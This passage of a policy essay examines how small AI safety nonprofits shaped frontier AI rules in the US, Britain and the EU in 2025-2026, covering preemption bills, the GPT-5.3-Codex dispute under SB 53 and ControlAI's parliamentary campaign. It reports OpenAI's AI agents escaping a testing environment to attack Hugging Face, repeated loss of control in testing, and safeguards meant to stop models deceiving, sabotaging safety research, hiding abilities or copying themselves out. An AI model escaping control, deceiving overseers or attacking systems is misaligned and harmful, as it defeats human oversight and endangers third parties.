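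The other law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing real or AI-generated sexual images without consent and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them. Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, and it had already passed the Senate when Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation started a joint campaign in late 2024. They opened a public petition and got more than 30 organisations to sign a letter to House leaders. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative American Principles Project and included a software industry association.

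Nothing in the law's text can be traced to this campaign. The campaign wanted the House to act before the end of 2024, but Trump didn't sign the bill until May 2025. The coalition's support can't by itself explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, because the same letter also supported the DEFIANCE Act, which had passed the Senate too but isn't on Encode's list of wins. The campaign may have helped keep pressure on the House. Encode had backed Cruz on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it was fighting his moratorium within weeks of the bill's signing.

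### Three federal proposals in 2026

By 2026 the argument was about what Congress should offer in return for overriding state laws. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. In *Congress Should Do Something*, his assessment of the first proposal, LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) credits the announcement with a remarkable shift in Washington. The announcement persuaded Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to work on a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium.

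They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, described the draft's safety rules as leading state laws raised to national standards. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft.

The table's main sources are Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) for the first proposal, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the second and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) for the third.

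| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | In the framework behind it, makers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
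| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, register, report incidents | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents |
| Outside review | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Registered evaluators, at regular intervals |
| Who can halt a dangerous model | No special emergency power reported | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
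| Whistleblower protection | Yes, but limited | None | Yes |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Those on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Some on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

All three proposals go beyond the state laws in some ways. Illinois auditors check whether a company has kept its own promises. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge whether the largest companies had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it. Bullock also valued the June draft's rulemaking powers because a federal agency could set a minimum standard. California's law lets a company comply with a vague framework, and he gives xAI's as an example.

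The dispute over the June draft was about how many state laws it would override. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, plus two other California laws. Bullock expected courts to find that it overrode many more, because they would look at what a law does in practice. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law may regulate. By the same logic, a child safety rule for chatbots could count as a rule on AI development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

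On 18 June, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a joint letter against the draft, signed by groups including the service workers' union SEIU. In the letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026), the groups accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass those separately. State lawmakers sent their own letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reported that Lieu and his fellow chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft couldn't be a basis for productive dialogue.

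The FRONTIER Act answered much of this criticism. It preserved state laws on child safety and on how people use AI, and cut the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *What They’re Saying*, a list of favourable reactions from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the act "meaningfully better" than the draft but said some important issues remained. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

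Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that preemption would start at once while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill also left companies to decide whether to release a risky model, unless the government stepped in. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

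Anthropic's draft sets stricter conditions for stopping a model. The danger would have to be imminent, put more than 50 lives or $1 billion at risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Its draft would give the company a single national standard and, like the FRONTIER Act, override parts of the state laws that Encode and others had worked for.

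### Congress after the midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They take control in January. A federal AI law will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September he dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that AI would take over. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

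Trahan has moved closer to the groups' position. On 19 November she published a summary under which the FRONTIER Act would no longer preempt state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Illinois could presumably keep any stricter audit rules. By 29 November she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it was unclear who would decide which law was more protective. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

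### Did the coalition turn down a good deal?

In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that AI safety groups had rejected the Great American AI Act draft too quickly. He liked the draft and thought its safety gains were real. In his view, the groups were betting that they would keep being offered better terms, and had tied themselves to the broad alliance that beat the moratorium. Unions and child safety groups in that alliance would never trade away state laws for rules on frontier AI alone, so it is hard to get the alliance, which was built to oppose preemption, to support a deal that includes some.

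Leicht's main example is a campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation against Trahan. He says its ads didn't mention the draft's safety provisions and were full of claims linking preemption to violent crime. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doesn't think the draft would have passed even without the campaign. He worries more about the effect on the next politician who wants safer frontier AI but disagrees with the coalition on something else, because that politician has now seen how it treated Trahan.

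The best reply is that state laws improve the terms of any later federal deal, and the record since 2025 supports this. The moratorium included nothing in exchange for blocking state laws. The June draft included audits and published frameworks, with some clauses copied almost word for word from SB 53. The July bill overrode far fewer state laws, and under the November summary the stricter state laws would stand. State laws also give companies a reason to bargain, since a single federal standard is worth more to them when several states have their own. If the moratorium had passed, companies would have had much less to gain from a federal law.

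Bullock takes a position between the two. He thought the June draft contained the best federal safety framework so far but would do more harm than good as written, because it would also block stronger state laws in the next three years. He predicted that most AI safety advocates would drop their opposition if the draft overrode only the frontier laws. Something like this happened in July, when the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan reported that the consumer group Public Knowledge had gone from opposing the draft to backing the FRONTIER Act. The alliance seems more flexible than Leicht feared.

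Some Republicans who oppose broad preemption might also accept a deal. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose frontier AI bill failed in 2026, said in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks while states keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

It's harder to show that rejecting the draft caused the better terms. The FRONTIER Act appeared the week news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment, and Trahan proposed the floor after her party had won the midterms. Some terms also got worse. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal agency in charge and protected some whistleblowers. The July bill dropped that protection, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* expects the new office to have fewer resources.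 Preemption that would have ended after three years became permanent. Waiting also has drawbacks. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, an improvised step that Bullock blames on the lack of a federal framework.

The new Congress will test both views. If it passes a law with strong audits and a power to halt dangerous models, and lets stricter state laws stand, the groups were probably right to hold out. If there's still no federal law by the end of 2028, or only one weaker than the June draft, Leicht's criticism will look much stronger. A bill that overrode only state frontier AI laws, in exchange for tougher federal ones, would show whether unions and child safety groups can accept that trade. The number of sponsors is another sign. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight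 of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the same six House members who had released the June draft, so the campaign against Trahan hadn't driven any of them away, but nobody new had joined them.

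## What do small groups do once a law is in force?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it does little unless somebody checks whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, but private parties can't, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. A nonprofit that finds a breach can only report it to the attorney general and tell the press.

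*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as one under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that proposed this approach, so the report is not a neutral assessment of it. But the report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI. Until the state does, much of the checking falls to whoever reads the published documents.

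### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. A model at that level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, that it had no definitive proof of such abilities. It applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

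Within days, Tyler Johnston's group, The Midas Project, alleged that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to prevent misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, in this case by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

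The dispute is about when the framework requires these safeguards. OpenAI had already written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring safeguards whenever OpenAI uses a High-rated model internally. It said it had meant to require them only when that rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on its reading the framework did not require extra safeguards.

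Encode's Nathan Calvin replied on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

### Which reading is stronger?

SB 53 was five weeks old, so no court had ruled on how to interpret a company's framework. A judge could ask what an ordinary reader would take the passage to mean or what OpenAI meant by it. The first approach suits a disclosure law better because people outside the company have only the published text to rely on. If a company could wait until release day to explain what it meant, it could escape almost any promise. OpenAI also conceded that its words allow the stricter reading.

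OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. To do either, a model would need to be good at hacking and able to keep working at it without help, so it makes some sense to require both abilities before the safeguards apply. A judge may also hesitate to fine a company over wording that can reasonably be read two ways, particularly when the company wrote the framework itself and is free to change it.

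However, OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed it as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing tests for it. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it still had no robust test or threshold and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line.

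Even if a judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have to defend its view that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card also partly supports the group. It reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to justify confidently ruling out long-range autonomy, though it doesn't show that the model could sabotage a research lab undetected.

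If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI has little other defense. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

The Midas Project seems to have the better case on the wording of the law. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance, but that charge would be harder to prove because the law partly protects companies that make false statements unintentionally. Little money was at stake either way, though nobody knows how many $1 million violations a single release could count as. Johnston called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company picks its own plan, may change it, and has to be honest about whether it followed it.

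### What California did next

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California doesn't appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

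The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers the community), but not SB 53. SB 53 may have been a poor fit because it requires a company to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. The monitoring rule that OpenAI requested in August would fill part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it would cover conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data.

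The lawsuit still resembles The Midas Project's complaint in alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed signs for weeks that its AI agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later, only when Hugging Face told the company. This doesn't prove that the safeguards disputed in February would have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. But The Midas Project had drawn attention to weak protection against misaligned models five months before one caused an international incident.

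### Checking promises against public documents

Anyone can retrace The Midas Project's allegation without leaked information by finding the promise in the framework, checking in the system card whether the model reached the level at which the promise applies, and then looking for the safeguard. The last step takes the most judgement, because a company may have a safeguard without describing it.

A watchdog also has to keep old versions of these documents. Companies may rewrite their frameworks, so the text online today may not be the one that applied when a model was released. OpenAI has said it will make its meaning more explicit in future versions. A watchdog with the February text can check whether a later version clarifies the old promise or weakens it.

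In this case the method produced a public answer within five days of the release. By then OpenAI was defending its reading in Fortune, and the attorney general's office had been asked about it. There is no evidence that OpenAI added safeguards to the model as a result.

The group also benefited from OpenAI's candour. The system card disclosed the High rating, the company's narrower reading of its own framework and the shortcomings of its monitoring. A company that disclosed less would have been harder to catch. Vague promises are also hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review by AI Lab Watch, found the framework's treatment of misalignment underspecified. It objected that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If regulators punish only clear breaches of specific promises, companies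 have a reason to make vaguer ones.

### Commenting on proposed rules

Passing a law leaves many details open. Ziosi names several that California still has to settle, including how much detail frameworks should include and how officials should sort information about incidents. New York's new AI office can issue its own regulations. Federal agencies generally have to invite and consider written comments on a proposed rule before they make it final. Comments cost little to submit, so this is one of the few places where a group with three employees can take part on the same formal terms as Google.

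In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence such comments contain. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and files without usable text, they had 2,664 left. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a test against hand-labelled documents, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about four fifths of what it returned was correct.

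The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant. The first column of numbers below is derived from their estimates for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
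| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | More than 3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | More than 5 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Businesses | 4.0 | |
| Individuals | 2.5 | Fewer |

Civil society organisations, the category that includes most nonprofits, also cited about twice as many legal and government sources as businesses. This is evidence against the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. But companies may leave some of this work to their trade associations, which cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses. The difference in total citations between nonprofits and trade associations was small enough to be due to chance.

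Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options a regulator considers instead of arguing for one. The data support this only weakly, because a group can cite many kinds of sources in arguing for a single rule, and the study didn't record which options a comment favoured. Encode, which sponsors bills, is plainly an advocate. Nonprofits also cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

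The study cannot show whether any of this evidence changed a rule. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so there was no outcome to measure. The study also doesn't separate small nonprofits from large ones, and large ones with research departments may account for much of the difference.

Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is less encouraging for small groups. Studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments, but that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. But former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations,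 which a small group of specialists can provide.

### What outsiders can't find out

Even a skilled reader can learn only so much from public documents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which The Midas Project could hardly have worked out from system cards. The risk summaries that developers send California about internal use are also confidential.

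A watchdog can't force a company to answer questions either. OpenAI has subpoenaed The Midas Project, but the group has no such power over OpenAI. Even California, which can issue subpoenas, struggled to get answers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, nearly as many people as Encode's entire staff.

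The amount of reading is also a problem. The note at the centre of the February dispute was in subsection 5.2.1.5 of a long technical document. If six developers each released a frontier model every two months, there would be 36 reports a year, and an employee who spent a week on each would have 16 weeks left for everything else, including holidays. A group of this size has to choose which releases to examine, and it will probably choose those from famous companies and those already in the news.

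The Illinois audits may take over part of small groups' work from 2028. Auditors will examine whether a developer kept to its framework, as The Midas Project did with OpenAI, but they will be able to look at evidence inside the company. Small groups could then spend more of their time on whether the commitments in the framework are strong enough.

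## How does their role differ in Britain and the European Union?

In the United States, a small group can propose a bill in California, take the text to New York or Illinois once it has passed, and file a brief if a company challenges the law in court. Britain has no equivalent of the states, and its government controls most of Parliament's time. The European Union had a law on general-purpose AI models before any American state did, but the law left much of the detail to officials and appointed experts.

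### ControlAI's briefings

The best-documented British campaign is by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. ControlAI also campaigns abroad and may well have more than ten staff, but one policy adviser, usually with one colleague, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, as García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

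ControlAI began by asking lawmakers it didn't know for a meeting. At the first briefing, its staff explained why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. They then asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement that calls superintelligence a national and global security threat and asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI wanted the signatures to create what it calls common knowledge. A lawmaker who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a list of colleagues who have signed makes it easier to speak up. Later meetings dealt with particular debates and amendments, and ControlAI says it then moved from asking for regulation in general to arguing for a prohibition.

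ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them attended only by lawmakers' staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, or about 59 briefings in a House of Commons of 650, and members of the House of Lords made up 35%. Another 22% were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster but whose names count towards the total on the statement.

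By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In its impact report for 2025, ControlAI claimed that it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and gained more than 110 supporters. If nobody signed without a briefing, just over half of those it met agreed to sign. This is a good success rate for a handful of people making cold approaches. But signing committed lawmakers to very little, since the statement contained no bill to vote for.

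It's also hard to tell how many of the signatories needed persuading. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests closely match ControlAI's aims, and the group says its work led to two Lords debates. But the peer said a book had started a lifelong interest in the subject, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

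### A bill without the government's support

ControlAI later did much of what a bill's sponsor does in California. It drafted a bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group's *Campaign Statement* says it also presented a full draft to the prime minister's office and invited members of either house of Parliament to introduce it.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, took up the offer and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging the country's security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to such systems, and it calls on Britain to lead an international coalition for a global ban. Sobel has written that he joined ControlAI's coalition of more than 125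 parliamentarians. The campaign clearly took part in lawmaking, since it found both the text of the bill and an MP to introduce it.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on 8 September, the day Sobel was due to present the bill for a ban, that the government would not back it. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

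That refusal mattered more than the number of supporters because Sobel's was a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. In California, by contrast, KQED found that sponsored bills usually become law. Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called much further progress unlikely and described private members' bills as mainly a way to raise awareness and put pressure on the government.

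Ministers had shown little interest in a milder law either. The previous Labour government, under Keir Starmer, had promised comprehensive AI legislation and never introduced it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in the autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. A technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids training a model.

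### Amending a government bill

An amendment to a government bill has better prospects because the bill already has time set aside for it. Encode similarly used the annual defence bill in Congress. ControlAI says it advised on an amendment that would have let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and that more than ten MPs supported it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water.

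By 11 September the British government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

A month later, the government moved some way towards its critics. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the same bill could address loss of control over AI, for instance through reports of near misses. The policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

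The government then tabled an amendment on 19 October, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Jack Miller of the firm HelmGuard, however, considers it too weak. He says in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary.

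This clause is the closest ControlAI's campaign has come to a legislative result. The group had helped put loss of control on the agenda, and ministers may have offered the clause as a smaller measure after refusing the kill switch. But Miller writes that the clause is widely credited to the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Reports followed of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, so ministers had plenty of reason to act even if no one had briefed them.

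### The prime minister's change of course

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, as AI came closer to improving itself without human involvement. He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he wants other countries to accept: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be used for good and kept from bad actors.

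ControlAI had been asking for an international agreement long before Burnham took office in July, but the compact he described would not ban superintelligence. Its incident reports and independent checks are closer to what Encode and its allies want in the United States.

Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. The week before, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline, and there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about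 AI.

The institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, so British ministers already have much of the expertise that makes up Hall and Deardorff's subsidy. A small group can therefore offer them less than it can offer a backbencher or a Californian senator.

No bill on frontier AI had followed by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation, and the cyber bill had not yet passed.

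Small groups may have a better chance of influencing policy through the select committees, which examine government policy and publish the evidence they receive. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in Britain's rules, including on independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop dangerous systems. The committee, which includes MPs from three parties, can't make the government legislate, but a minister will find its report harder to dismiss than a campaign group's bill.

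### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, the main decisions about frontier models were already law when small groups joined the drafting. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far above California's maximum for a single violation.

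The Act leaves the practical detail to a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce those risks, and how companies govern them. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments on each, with a two-week comment period for the first. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025.

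Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, a small AI policy nonprofit in Berlin, was a vice-chair for technical measures and worked under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His part in the drafting was more direct and better documented than any Encode can show for SB 53. But he served as an independent expert, not on KIRA's behalf, and the published drafts don't show who wrote which clause. Hundreds of groups took part only by sending comments, and the record seldom shows whether a comment changed anything.

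Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers could attend special workshops with the chairs, while civil society was limited to large meetings and written comments. When the Commission set up the process, it explained that providers were the Code's main addressees and that everyone else would receive minutes of the workshops. The minutes made the workshops less secret but didn't let other groups answer a company's argument while the chairs were hearing it. Similarly, the Act says the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process".

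The second draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider, against the wishes of civil rights groups. The final Code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. AI safety groups worry about most of these, but several large developers already covered them in their own frameworks, so the final list can't show whether the safety groups persuaded anyone.

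### How the institutions compare

| | California | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can advance a text | Any legislator, often with an outside sponsor | Mainly ministers, who control most of the time for debate | The Commission proposes laws; independent chairs drafted the Code |
| What a small group can supply | A draft, evidence, witnesses and allies | Briefings, draft bills and amendments, evidence to committees | Detailed comments on technical drafts |
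| Main obstacle | Amendments or the governor's veto | A government unwilling to give a bill time | Hundreds of competing comments, and companies' extra access |
| Frontier rules by early December 2026 | SB 53 in force | No dedicated law; a clause on AI incidents in a bill still to pass | AI Act and Code of Practice |

Nonprofits can do much the same work in Britain as in the United States. ControlAI wrote a bill, found an author and gathered supporters, much as the sponsors of SB 53 did. American institutions matter most at the next stage, when a legislator can get a bill to a vote without the executive's backing. Newsom had to veto SB 1047 publicly and give reasons, whereas the British government can let a private member's bill run out of time.

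The comparison is limited because ControlAI asked for far more than Encode did. A ban on superintelligence might have failed in California too, and a British bill limited to safety frameworks and incident reports might have won over some ministers. But the British government did not produce even the AI bill it had promised, which suggests that a modest request would also have struggled before the summer of 2026.

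The European process rewards a different skill. Any group could apply to join, but commenting usefully on the Code meant reading a long technical draft and proposing better wording within weeks. This suits small teams of specialists and does little for groups whose strength is petitions or a long list of allies. Work on the Code can also matter outside Europe. OpenAI, for example, tried to get California to accept the Code in place of the state's own rules.

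Compliance is harder for nonprofits to check in Europe than in California. Companies that sign the Code send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European group could still check whatever a company publishes for California, as The Midas Project did, but the fuller versions may be visible only to the regulator.

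## How much more money and staff does the industry have?

Small nonprofits compete with companies and investors who can pay for lobbyists, advertising and election campaigns all at once. It makes sense to measure these separately because they have different purposes and the gap is much wider in some than in others. Lobbyists talk to officials about particular bills, advertising is meant to change public opinion, and election spending is meant to change who holds office.

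### Federal lobbying

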